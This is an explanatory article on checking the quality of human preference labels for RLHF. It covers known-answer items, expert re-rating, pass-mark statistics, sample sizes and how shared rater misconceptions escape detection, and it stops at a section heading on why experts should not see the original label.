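# Known-answer items, expert re-rating and agreement rates as quality checks on human preference data

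## How preference labels are made and how they go wrong

Human preference data consists of judgments about which of two answers from a language model is better. Developers collect these judgments for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. By then the model writes fluently, but it also reproduces the errors and abuse in its sources. Nobody has found a formula for a good answer that a computer could optimise, so developers ask people to compare answers. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, gives the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

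Human labelers make mistakes, and a developer who trains on their judgments needs to estimate how often. Developers commonly mix in items with known answers, have an expert re-rate a sample, and measure how often labelers agree with one another. All three checks reveal carelessness. A mistake that most labelers share is harder to find, because labelers who make the same mistake still agree.

### One comparison from start to finish

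In an invented example, a prompt asks how an aeroplane wing produces lift, and the model under training writes two responses. Response A says, in a confident, tidy paragraph, that air passing over the curved top of the wing has further to travel, so it must speed up to rejoin the air from below at the trailing edge, and that faster air has lower pressure. Response B explains, more clumsily, that the wing turns air downwards and the air pushes the wing up in return, that the pressure above the wing is lower, and that the two streams do not meet up again at the trailing edge. B is right, and A's claim that the streams rejoin is false, although schoolbooks have repeated it for decades.

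A *comparison* consists of a prompt and two responses. A *rater* (also called a labeler, annotator or contractor) picks one of the responses, and the recorded pick is a *preference label*. Both responses normally come from the model being trained or a closely related one because, as Lambert explains, a model trains more reliably on labels for output like its own than on labels for text from unrelated models.

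The rater follows an instruction document, often a long one covering priorities and corner cases, and answers on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better"; Anthropic's early RLHF work used eight points, which rules out ties. Before training, developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice, so a strong preference, a slight one and a misclick all look the same in the data. The label also records only which of the two responses the rater chose, and both may be wrong.

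Where several raters have judged the same comparison, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority. The labels then go into a *reward model*, a model that learns from them to give any response a score. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of the same textbook, sets out the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

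$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result because only the difference counts. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over the whole dataset, which widens the gap in favour of whichever response the rater chose. The calculation uses only the rater's label, not any facts about wings or air, to determine which response should score higher.

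The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* traces the formula to Bradley and Terry's 1952 work. It cautions that the formula gives each response a single fixed score, even though people's preferences drift as they label and depend on how the question is framed.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A label on the wing comparison can thus affect answers to questions that no rater saw. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, but they need trustworthy labels just as much.

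### What makes a label correct

Calling a preference label wrong requires a standard for the right one, and there are at least three. The right label may be the one that follows the written instructions, the one that picks the factually correct response, or the one that truthfully reports which response the rater prefers.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a related distinction among three roles a rater can play. Under "extension", raters try to answer as the designers would. Under "evidence", they give the designers new information about the facts or about what the wider community thinks. Under "authority", they are entitled to decide the matter as members of a group that represents the public. The labeling for InstructGPT, an early model OpenAI trained with RLHF, was plainly extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote in their 2022 paper that "we are aligning to our preferences",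 and they answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

A known answer makes sense under the first two meanings of "correct". If the instructions rank accuracy above polish, the designers who wrote them can say that B wins the wing comparison, and a rater who picks A has departed from the instructions. If the question is which explanation is true, someone who knows aerodynamics can settle it. The designers cannot easily be mistaken about what they want, so Coyne treats agreement with labels they wrote as a mark of the extension model. They can be mistaken about lift, however, so their labels on a question of fact are only as good as their knowledge of the subject.

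When raters choose which of two birthday messages they prefer, the question is one of taste, and a label fixed in advance tests only whether they share the taste of whoever fixed it. What the public prefers is a kind of fact that people can be wrong about, but the way to establish it is to poll a suitable group, and disagreement in a poll is part of the result. Coyne therefore advises against both designer-written labels and agreement measures when raters represent a population.

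Real projects rarely separate these meanings. The InstructGPT instructions asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which, as Coyne points out, leaves a rater unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. Anthropic's researchers, in their 2022 paper on RLHF, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such interpretations can differ. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each may be consistent from one week to the next, so asking the same person twice would not reveal a problem. But the second rater will fail a test written by someone who interprets the word as the first rater does. Unless the instructions define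 "helpful", it is hard to call that failure an error.

### The careless click and the convincing mistake

Like the wing comparison, the next example has a right answer. A prompt asks for a three-sentence summary of an email. One response gives three accurate sentences, while the other runs to a page and gets the sender's name wrong. A rater near the end of a shift clicks on the second. This is a *random error*, a wrong label that is independent of other raters' errors on the same comparison. A few extra labels will usually correct it. If each of five raters independently makes a mistake one time in ten, the majority will be wrong less than one time in a hundred.

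If the same five people, none of them an engineer, label the wing comparison, nearly all of them pick response A because it reads better and matches what they half remember from school. This is a *shared error*, a wrong label that most raters give on the same comparison for the same reason. The comparison is a *misleading comparison*, one in which the worse response looks better to most raters. Extra labels make matters worse here. If nine raters in ten would pick A, a majority of five picks it more than 99% of the time, and the wrong label looks nearly certain to be right.

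A model of rater behaviour from Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, makes the difference easy to see. They wanted to sort attentive from casual users of chat products, who sometimes get two responses and a request to choose. Each user has an attentiveness η between 0 and 1, and picks the first response with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where p is the share of the whole population that prefers it. At η = 0 the user tosses a coin. At η = 1 the user is what Cai and Li call a perfect annotator, one who follows the population.

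With p = 0.9 for the false explanation (A) in the wing comparison, under this formula the coin-tosser picks A half the time, a half-attentive user 70% of the time, and the perfect annotator 90% of the time, so greater care makes the label worse. This is not a fault in a model built to find inattention, but the model describes only random error. A filter based on it would favour the raters who are most reliably misled by A.

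Real carelessness is also less random than a coin toss. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that disagreement is mostly random error when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort them. They think many comparisons with a clear quality difference meet those conditions. Value-laden questions often fail to meet them, because people asked about something they have no opinion on will still answer, relying on whatever is in front of them. In two public datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters skewed the results. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, whereas purely random errors would mostly have cancelled out. Harm is a contested matter, however, so these figures may not carry over to questions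 such as which summary got the sender's name right.

### Three sources of a second opinion

Each of the three checks sets a rater's label beside some other judgment. They differ in who supplies that judgment and when.

A *known-answer item*, also called a gold item or golden question, is a comparison whose label someone on the project has decided before the rater sees it. The project mixes these items into the ordinary work and compares the rater's picks with the *answer key*, the set of labels it treats as correct. The check covers only the comparisons chosen for it.

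In an *expert re-rating*, someone more qualified than the original rater, or closer to the project, rejudges a sample of comparisons that already have labels. The advantage is that the sample can come from the real labeling work, but expert time is expensive, so the sample is usually small.

The *agreement rate* is the share of comparisons on which two raters chose the same response. They judge each comparison at about the same time, and nobody needs to know the right answer. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa correct the raw share for agreement by chance.

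These checks require some control over the labeling work, so they are suited to paid raters. Cai and Li note that the operator of a chat product cannot plant known-answer questions among users' own queries or require users to label the same thing twice, and that having experts validate every unique prompt would be impractical.

### Who does the rating, and what developers publish

Most developers buy preference labels from outside companies. Lambert writes that a developer usually signs a contract with a data company, agrees on the instructions with it, and receives labels in weekly batches. A contract of around $500,000 might run for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and developers expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. Raters for mathematics and coding are in such demand that developers have to book them weeks ahead. Many teams also use labels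 from AI models, either instead of human labels or alongside them, and Lambert writes that the exact balance in the latest models is unknown.

Raters have become more qualified. In 2026 the Turkish news site bianet reported on platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which supply developers including OpenAI and Meta with specialists such as programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. Specialist raters should reduce shared errors within their own fields, since an engineer would probably have caught the false claim about the wing, but a comparison may not be sent to someone with the relevant expertise.

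Working conditions can make careful rating harder. One contractor told bianet that her client had sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the rubrics kept changing and team leads rarely answered questions. Her colleagues worried that one poorly rated task could end their contracts, so someone was evidently grading their work, though the article does not identify the grader or the standard. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. Among those given an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. A union and an advocacy group collected these self-reports, which cover all kinds of data work. Still, short deadlines plausibly lead to both misclicks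 and factual mistakes, since hurried raters are more likely to slip and have less time to check claims.

Developers publish very little about any of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the most opaque topics. The indicators cover the main sources of new human-generated data, the instructions given to the people who produced it, and their pay, location and protections. None specifically covers how a company checks the labels, so a company could get a perfect score without publishing an agreement rate.

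Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical document released with the model in July 2026, has one paragraph on the company's crowd workers. It says that they come through data work platforms and do "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and it sets out the company's expectations on pay and workplace safety. It does not mention quality checks on their labels. Even among open models, according to Lambert, none as of 2026 has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of the methods behind it; the largest recent human datasets that developers have released for models are those in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

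## Known-answer items: how they are made, hidden and scored

AI developers publish little about their checks, so most of the public evidence on known-answer items comes from crowdsourcing, the practice of splitting work into small tasks and paying many people online to do them. Search engines and image datasets relied on such workers long before chatbots did. Known-answer items are harder to use with preference labels because some comparisons are a matter of taste and have no right label, unlike the question of whether a photograph contains a face.

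### From choosing the items to acting on the scores

To test raters on a job of 10,000 comparisons, a project manager picks some as test items, preferably from the same pool as the rest so that they look alike, and writes an answer key. The email summaries make a good item because anyone who reads the instructions and both responses will pick the short, accurate one. The labeling software mixes the unmarked test items in with the ordinary comparisons, shuffles the order of the two responses, and records each rater's score.

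Some projects use known-answer items to screen annotators before hiring them. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this when they needed people to compare responses for *HREF*, a test of how well language models follow instructions. They gave 50 candidates on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, ten comparisons in which one response was clearly better. Candidates had to get at least nine right, and they hired 16 of the 50.

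Other projects keep testing workers during the job. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier project that gave workers one test item for every four ordinary ones. The project warned workers whose accuracy fell too low, advised them to reread the instructions, and blocked them if they did not improve.

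A manager can also tell raters the right answer as soon as they respond, so that the test trains them as well. Hettiachchi and colleagues call this "visible gold". They asked workers to draw a box around every face in photographs of up to 14 people, and accuracy fell as the pictures got more crowded. Visible gold made the boxes more accurate, but paying more for crowded pictures, paying a bonus afterwards, splitting the task into parts and having workers improve on one another's boxes did not. Testing both at the start and regularly afterwards worked better than either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses helped further. The best version was 7.5% more accurate than the one without visible gold.

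Feedback that shows a rater the official answer also reveals that the item was a test, and other raters may soon hear about it from her. Hettiachchi and colleagues also cite evidence that the examples chosen for training can bias the people who learn from them. If the key is wrong, feedback teaches the mistake to raters who would otherwise have got the comparison right.

### Where the answer key comes from

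Project staff often write the answer key themselves. Mathews, Xie and He (2018) did this in *SemStyle*, where workers judged computer-generated captions for photographs. In one task, workers rated how well a caption fitted its photograph on a four-point scale. In another, they said whether it read like part of a story or like a plain description. The researchers labelled a small set of clear examples, and CrowdFlower, the platform that supplied the workers, mixed these in and required at least 70% accuracy on them.

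Many workers missed the same few items, and Mathews and colleagues revised or removed them. Workers could also challenge the answer key, and some challenges succeeded. Both practices help when an item is ambiguous or the staff have made a mistake, but most workers may also miss an item because they are wrong. Suppose someone who knows aerodynamics had put the wing comparison into a test, with response B as the right answer. Nearly every rater would have missed it, and a manager who drops frequently missed items would have removed the only item in the set that exposed a shared error.

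Someone has to examine the item to find out which of these has happened, and sometimes the experts are at fault. Two audits in 2026 found wrong keys in benchmarks, which are sets of problems for testing AI models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems that software developers had screened by hand, and it uses automatic tests to judge solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, and the news site The Decoder. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Epoch AI also has its own benchmark, FrontierMath, with problems written by mathematicians. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) presented a corrected version after an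 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

Advanced mathematics is much harder to check than a summary of an email, so these rates probably overstate the problem with simple preference items. But a preference item is unlikely to get as much scrutiny as a prominent benchmark. The SWE-bench audit suggests looking for bad keys among the items that otherwise capable solvers keep failing, which is where Mathews and colleagues looked.

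They also needed more test items, because CrowdFlower never showed a worker the same one twice, so the number of test items limited how much work each person could do. On the platform's advice, they added ordinary items on which all three workers had given the same answer.

*How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) proposes having crowd workers produce most of an answer key, and describes keys written by hired experts as expensive, slow and error-prone. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, where an in-house platform collected judgments on search results. In their plan, a small expert-made set gives a rough idea of which workers are reliable. The platform then sends a candidate item to one worker after another, favouring the reliable ones, until the answer looks settled. That item joins the test and helps identify reliable workers for the next one, so an error in the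 early items could influence who decides the later answers.

Their mathematical model defines the correct answer as the one workers are most likely to give, and assumes this answer is the same for every worker. That is reasonable when the aim is to learn what the crowd thinks. But on a question of fact, if workers share an error, the answer key records it as correct.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) use a reward model to choose the items. For each unlabelled comparison, the model estimates the probability that the first response is better. They select the comparisons with estimates furthest from one half and use the response the model favours as the key. To check the method, they ran a publicly available reward model on six existing datasets. For the 10% of comparisons with the most extreme estimates, the model matched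 the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most datasets. Two other reward models gave similar results. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts could then remove unsuitable items from the selected set by hand.

This method takes little effort, and the items come from the real work. The high match rate shows that the reward model predicts the recorded labels, though Liu and colleagues take it to mean that the model recovers the true preferences. The recorded labels may be wrong, and in one of the six datasets, UltraFeedback, they come from GPT-4 rather than from people. If nearly all the raters whose labels trained a reward model liked the false explanation of lift, the model could well favor it with high confidence, and the wing comparison would then enter the test with A as the right answer.

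A program can also make new items by altering old ones. Oleson and colleagues proposed this method, called "programmatic gold", in 2011. Liu and colleagues and Hettiachchi and colleagues both describe it as a way to get many items at little extra cost. People first audit past work to decide which alterations to make, and a program then applies them. For preference data, one might take an accurate summary, change the sender's name in a copy, and ask raters to choose between the two. The copy is worse because it contains an inserted error, so the correct answer does not depend on a vote or on anyone's taste. But the test covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to insert.

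### What a pass mark lets through

Suppose that a rater gets a share *a* of comparisons like the test items right, and that her mistakes are independent of one another. If the test has 20 items and the pass mark is 16, the probability that she passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{s=16}^{20} \binom{20}{s}\, a^{s} (1-a)^{20-s}$$

Each term gives the probability of getting exactly *s* items right. For someone who clicks at random, *a* is one half and all 1,048,576 sequences of right and wrong answers are equally likely. Only 6,196 of them contain 16 or more right answers, so the random clicker passes 0.6% of the time. A rater who is 75% accurate passes 41% of the time, and one who is 90% accurate passes 96% of the time.

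The same calculation works for other tests. The table gives the chance of passing for each kind of rater.

| Pass mark | Random clicker | 75% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 25% | 56% | 81% |
| 7 out of 10 | 17% | 78% | 99% |
| 9 out of 10 | 1% | 24% | 74% |
| 16 out of 20 | 0.6% | 41% | 96% |
| 83 out of 100 | under 0.1% | 4% | 99% |

Short tests can keep out random clickers but are poor at telling mediocre raters from good ones. With 20 items, a mediocre rater passes two times in five. Raising the pass mark to nine out of ten, as in the HREF exam, keeps out more mediocre raters but also rejects a quarter of the good ones. Separating the two groups well takes about 100 items.

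Guessing is also easier in preference work than in many other labeling tasks, since there are only two options. Someone clicking at random would get at least seven of ten items right less than 0.4% of the time on the four-point caption task in SemStyle, but 17% of the time when comparing two responses.

A manager usually knows a rater's score and wants to estimate the rater's true accuracy. A rater who gets 18 out of 20 items right has an observed accuracy of 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard one for proportions, runs from about 70% to 97%. A rater who fails with 15 right has an interval of about 53% to 89%. The two intervals overlap from about 70% to 89%, so the rater who passed may be no more accurate than the one who failed.

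Repeating the test helps screen out inaccurate raters. A rater who is 75% accurate has only a 7% chance of passing three 20-item tests in a row. But a rater who is 90% accurate has a 12% chance of failing at least one of the three. If a single failure means dismissal, a long project will lose some good raters by chance. Giving a warning and another test takes little effort and prevents most of these losses.

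Mistakes in the key cause more good raters to fail. If the key is wrong on two of the 20 items, a rater who is 90% accurate will usually be marked wrong on those two, and her chance of reaching 16 falls from 96% to 77%. A rater who shares the key's two mistakes, and matches it 90% of the time on every item, still passes 96% of the time. The project will therefore lose good raters faster than it loses raters who share the mistakes in the key.

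### How many items to use

Known-answer items take up paid rater time but produce no new labels. In HREF, raters earned $16 an hour and spent about three minutes on each comparison. At that rate, 20 known-answer items would take a rater an hour and cost $16.

*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, offers a rule of thumb that the number of known-answer items should be about the square root of the number of labels a rater provides. They studied how to combine people's estimates of quantities such as prices. In their simplest model, each worker's answers contain random noise and a constant bias, so that one worker guesses too high and another too low. The project uses the known-answer items to estimate each worker's bias, then subtracts it from the worker's other answers.

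Suppose that each worker has time for ℓ items, and that *k* of them have known answers. If *r* workers estimate each remaining item and the noise has variance σ², the average squared error after the correction is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

More known-answer items make the term in brackets smaller because they give a more precise estimate of each bias. They also make *r* smaller, because workers have time for only ℓ − *k* real items. With ℓ = 100, the error is lowest at *k* = 9 and almost the same at 10. Using either 1 or 50 known-answer items gives an error about 65% higher.

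The best number of known-answer items depends on how workers differ. The formula gives 12 items out of 100 if workers have no bias but some are noisier than others, and 15 if they differ in both bias and noise. A project can use far fewer if it estimates the workers' biases and the true answers together from all the data. For 10,000 target items and workers who label 100 each, one known-answer item per worker may be enough. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler warn that joint estimation works badly when the model of the workers is wrong. Such methods usually score workers by how well they agree with the others, which assumes that most people are right.

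The square-root rule is often repeated without mentioning that it was derived for numerical estimates, to correct everyone's answers. Most developers instead use known-answer items on preference labels to decide which raters to keep. For a rater with 100 labels, the rule gives ten items, which is too few for that decision. If the rater gets nine right, the 95% interval for her accuracy runs from 60% to 98%. For a rater with 400 labels, the rule gives about 20 items, and the limits of a 20-item test apply.

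### Raters who work to the test

The calculations so far treat each rater's accuracy as fixed. But careful reading is tiring, and a rater who knows how the test works can choose how carefully to read. Liu and colleagues modeled this choice using the branch of economics that studies how to pay someone whose effort the employer cannot see.

In the model, each rater picks a level of commitment θ. In one version, θ plays the same role as attentiveness in Cai and Li's formula. In another, θ multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a rater who makes less effort is more likely to pick the worse response. The company cannot see θ, so it estimates θ from the rater's answers to *n* known-answer items and pays a bonus if the estimate is above a threshold. The rater knows this and chooses θ to best balance expected pay against effort.

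If θ were fixed and safely above the threshold, a longer test would soon make a wrong verdict extremely unlikely, because the chance of one falls exponentially with *n*. A rater who can choose θ spoils this. Once the test is precise, anyone well above the threshold is almost certain of the bonus and gains almost nothing from further effort. She therefore eases off until she is close enough to the threshold for effort to matter again. In the simplest case, where each item gives a score that varies around θ with a variance of 1, the distance she keeps above the threshold shrinks roughly as

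$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

If the terms for the size of the bonus and the burden of effort cancel out, a rater who faces 20 items has a 4% chance of missing the bonus. With 100 items and the same effort, her chance would be 0.005%, but she puts in less effort when the test is longer, so it is 1.6%. In general, Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the outcome falls in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), and that no better rate is possible in the worst case.

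More items still help, but much more slowly than the textbook calculation suggests. A manager should also set the threshold just below the standard she wants, since raters in this model have no reason to go much beyond it. The model assumes that raters know the threshold and can work out the odds, but a contractor who does not know who is grading her work cannot do that. She may work harder than the model predicts, or she may give up on guessing what the graders want.

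Liu and colleagues drew two criteria for choosing items from the model. First, the answer should be highly certain, because when a comparison splits careful people evenly, a considered choice can't be distinguished from a random one. Their example of such a comparison is two competent answers to "What is the history of the bed?" Second, the item should resemble the ordinary comparisons in format and content. Otherwise raters may treat it differently, and their score will be a poor measure of the rest of their work.

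To test the criteria, they recruited 90 people on Prolific. Each person judged which response was safer in nine comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset. Two of the nine had known answers. For 45 of the raters, these two were ordinary comparisons on which a reward model's confidence was above 99.99%. In one, the prompt asked how to use social media to make an ex-partner feel bad, and one response advised against it while the other offered suggestions. The other 45 raters saw the same two comparisons, but with a sentence added to the prompt that said this was an attention check and told them which response to select, a method survey researchers often use. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both known-answer items right received a bonus of half that amount.

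Liu and colleagues then looked at accuracy on the other seven comparisons:

| Type of known-answer item | Got both right | Missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Comparison with an instruction added | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

In both groups, raters who passed the test did better on the rest. The gap was larger with the ordinary comparisons, and Liu and colleagues conclude that these identify good raters better.

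The experiment was small for that conclusion. The two gaps differ by about 4 points, and each rater's accuracy was calculated from only seven answers. If ten people in a group failed the test, chance alone would typically move their average by nearly 5 points. A two-item test is also crude, since someone clicking at random would pass it a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens of items and a hundred.

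Another problem with the instructed items was that the response raters were told to select was chosen at random. In the version printed in the paper, the sentence added to the ex-partner prompt tells raters to choose the hurtful suggestions. A rater who compared the two responses carefully but skimmed the end of the prompt would have picked the safer one and failed. This may have put some good raters in the failing group and narrowed the gap.

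The other seven comparisons were also easy. Liu and colleagues kept only those on which a reward model gave more than 90% probability to the response that earlier human raters had preferred, and they counted that response as correct. This makes sense for measuring attention, but it means the experiment can't show whether passing the test predicts good judgment on difficult comparisons. The raters also knew that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked like the other questions, and people who don't expect a check may behave differently.

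### When raters recognise the items

A known-answer item stops working when raters recognize it. An experienced rater may notice that a comparison is suspiciously easy or has turned up before. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that items drawn from a small pool repeat, and workers flag them. Raters can also tell each other what they have noticed.

A few raters can identify the known-answer items by comparing notes. Suppose each rater labels 380 ordinary comparisons drawn at random from 10,000, plus the same 20 known-answer items as everyone else. Three raters who compare notes will find about 21 comparisons that all three have seen, and 20 of these will be the known-answer items. They can then answer the shared comparisons carefully and click through everything else, as can anyone they tell. Their scores will look excellent, and the more the manager relies on the scores, the more raters gain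 by cheating.

The obvious remedy is a larger pool from which each rater gets a different random selection. In the example, if each rater got 20 items from a pool of 200, the three would share almost none. CrowdFlower's rule that no worker sees the same item twice prevents recognition from memory, but not collusion. Managers can also retire items after a number of uses. These measures require a steady supply of new items, which makes cheap methods such as altered copies and reward-model selection attractive despite their weaknesses. Drawing items from the real work, as Liu and colleagues do, makes each one harder to spot, although a test with only very easy comparisons may still stand out when most of the work is hard.

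As another remedy, Liu and colleagues point out that a company can draw its test items from comparisons that raters have already labelled. Raters cannot prepare for these items, but someone must then supply the right answers, which amounts to an expert re-rating.

### What the items catch and what they miss

Known-answer items are good at catching random clicking, and also inattention if there are enough of them to tell an occasional slip from a habit. If a rater has misread the instructions, her wrong answers will form a pattern. Someone who thinks that longer is better will fail on the email summaries and similar items but do well elsewhere, so a manager who looks at her individual answers can correct the misunderstanding instead of dismissing her. Items spread throughout the job also show drift, the gradual change in a rater's standards as she gets tired or bored.

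The score applies only to comparisons like the ones in the test, which are usually easy because a fair item needs a certain answer. Abraham and colleagues looked at 250,000 answers from 3,000 workers on Microsoft's platform. They sorted the workers into nine groups from best to worst, and the questions into nine groups from easiest to hardest. Good and poor workers differed very little on the easy questions, but the good ones were clearly better on the hard questions. The majority's answer was counted as correct, so errors that most workers shared would not show up in these figures. Difficulty was spread roughly evenly over a wide range, so a test made up of the easiest questions would leave out most of the work on which skill matters.

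HREF shows that raters who pass an exam can still disagree often on the actual work. The 16 people who passed then compared responses to real instructions, with four people judging each comparison and ties allowed. Lyu and colleagues measured how often one rater's choice matched the most common choice of the other three. The overall rate was 67.0%, compared with 48.2% for picking a response at random, and it ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% by category.

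Some of this disagreement is legitimate. Lyu and colleagues attribute the lower figures to open-ended tasks such as brainstorming, where people weigh content, detail and tone differently. But the lowest figure came from questions that raters had to judge without a source text, such as whether tomatoes contain MSG. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, agreement rose to 71.9%. Perhaps raters could check the passage when they had one and otherwise had to rely on what they already believed. The entrance exam could not have revealed this difference, because in every item it was easy to tell which response was better.

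A manager could include harder items with reliable keys, and even items designed to mislead. Without them, a good score is very little evidence that a rater can judge misleading comparisons. The usual ways of choosing items tend to leave these comparisons out or give them the wrong key. Staff who share the misconception write the wrong key, and so does a consensus of raters who share it. If the staff know the right answer, raters keep missing the item, and it looks like a bad question that should be removed. A rater can therefore score perfectly on 100 items and still choose the false explanation of lift every time she sees it.

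## Expert re-rating of sampled comparisons

Unlike a known-answer test, expert re-rating can check any comparison in the finished work. A manager with 10,000 labelled comparisons has an expert judge a random sample of them and counts how often the expert's picks differ from the original ones. The sample is as likely to include the wing comparison as any other, and an engineer who re-rates it will pick response B even if every rater picked A.

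Someone then has to settle each disagreement, because the expert may be wrong. Correcting only the sampled labels leaves most of the errors in place. If experts find 90 wrong labels among 400, the other 9,600 probably contain over 2,000 more. The manager has to find the cause and deal with it, by rewriting an unclear instruction, retraining the raters who misread it, sending one kind of comparison to specialists or returning the batch to the supplier.

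### Choosing the sample

A random sample gives an error rate for the whole batch. To find out which raters need help, a manager can take a fixed number of comparisons from each rater. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the field, describes projects that keep only the raters who agree closely with experts. But 400 re-ratings spread over 40 raters is only ten each, which is too few to decide which raters to keep, just as ten known-answer items would be.

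A manager can also pick comparisons that look suspicious, such as those where the raters split or someone answered within seconds. This finds more mistakes per hour of expert time. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), several language models first labelled the same utterances, and their disagreements determined which ones the experts saw. But looking for disagreement doesn't help find the wing comparison, because nearly all the raters chose A.

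A sample of suspicious items also gives a misleading picture of the whole batch. *StrictPRMBench* (2026), which tests methods of scoring a model's reasoning step by step, includes two human studies that illustrate this. The first used 200 pairs of reasoning traces, selected from cases where the methods disagreed, and most annotators had a preference in 114 of them (57%). The second drew 420 pairs from the ordinary pool, and most annotators had a preference in only 43 (10%).

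The remedy is to weight each group's disagreement rate by its share of the batch. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons look suspicious, and the manager draws 200 from these and 200 from the other 9,000. The expert disagrees with the original rating on 100 of the suspicious ones and 20 of the rest. The raw disagreement rate is 120 out of 400, or 30%. But the suspicious comparisons make up only a tenth of the batch, so the estimate for the batch is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10%, or 14%.

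Weighting a sample can change the conclusion drawn from it. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) compared two sets of answers to 179 questions in fields such as cardiology and immunology. On a sample of 22 questions, experts found that one set covered 24.9 points more of the required content. An AI judge had scored all 179 questions, and according to its scores, the sample contained too many questions with a large gap between the two sets. After correction for this, the experts' figure fell to 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0, so the advantage could be zero.

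### What 400 comparisons can show

If an expert re-rates *n* randomly chosen comparisons and differs on a share *p* of them, the usual 95% interval for the whole batch is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 90 differences in 400, *p* is 22.5% and the margin is 4.1 points, so the interval runs from about 18% to 27%. That is precise enough to tell a poor batch from a decent one, but not to tell whether this week's batch, at 22.5%, is better than last week's at 25%.

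A sample of 400 comparisons is almost as informative about a batch of a million as about a batch of 10,000. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved a related result for projects where some raters are careless or malicious. To keep nearly all the good items and let in at most a small share ε of bad ones, a manager has to check a number of items that grows roughly as 1/ε² but does not depend on the size of the dataset. The proof assumes that some raters are reliable, and each rater has to do much more work as ε shrinks.

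The expert's time limits how many comparisons can be re-rated. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper about a website where the public votes on pairs of model responses, graduate students re-rated some of the comparisons. They looked up facts as they went and took three to five minutes per comparison. The table assumes four minutes.

| Sample size | Expert hours | Margin at 22.5% | Expected examples of a kind that makes up 1% of the data | Highest plausible rate if nothing differs |
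|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | ±8.2 points | 1 | 3% |
| 400 | 27 | ±4.1 points | 4 | 0.75% |
| 1,600 | 107 | ±2.0 points | 16 | 0.19% |

An overall sample is a poor check on rare kinds of comparison. If explanations of physics make up 1% of the data, a sample of 400 will contain about four of them. If the raters were wrong on all four, that would add only one percentage point to the overall rate, well within the four-point margin of error. The manager would also learn little about physics, since the 95% interval for four differences out of four starts at about 51%. A kind that makes up 0.1% of the data has only a one-in-three chance of appearing in the sample. A manager who suspects trouble with physics should draw a separate sample of physics comparisons.

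The last column follows from a rule of thumb. If the true rate of differences is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* comparisons is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A true rate of 0.75% is therefore still plausible if a sample of 400 shows no differences. In a dataset of a million comparisons, that would be 7,500 labels, and they could all concern the same topic.

### Why the expert should not see the first label

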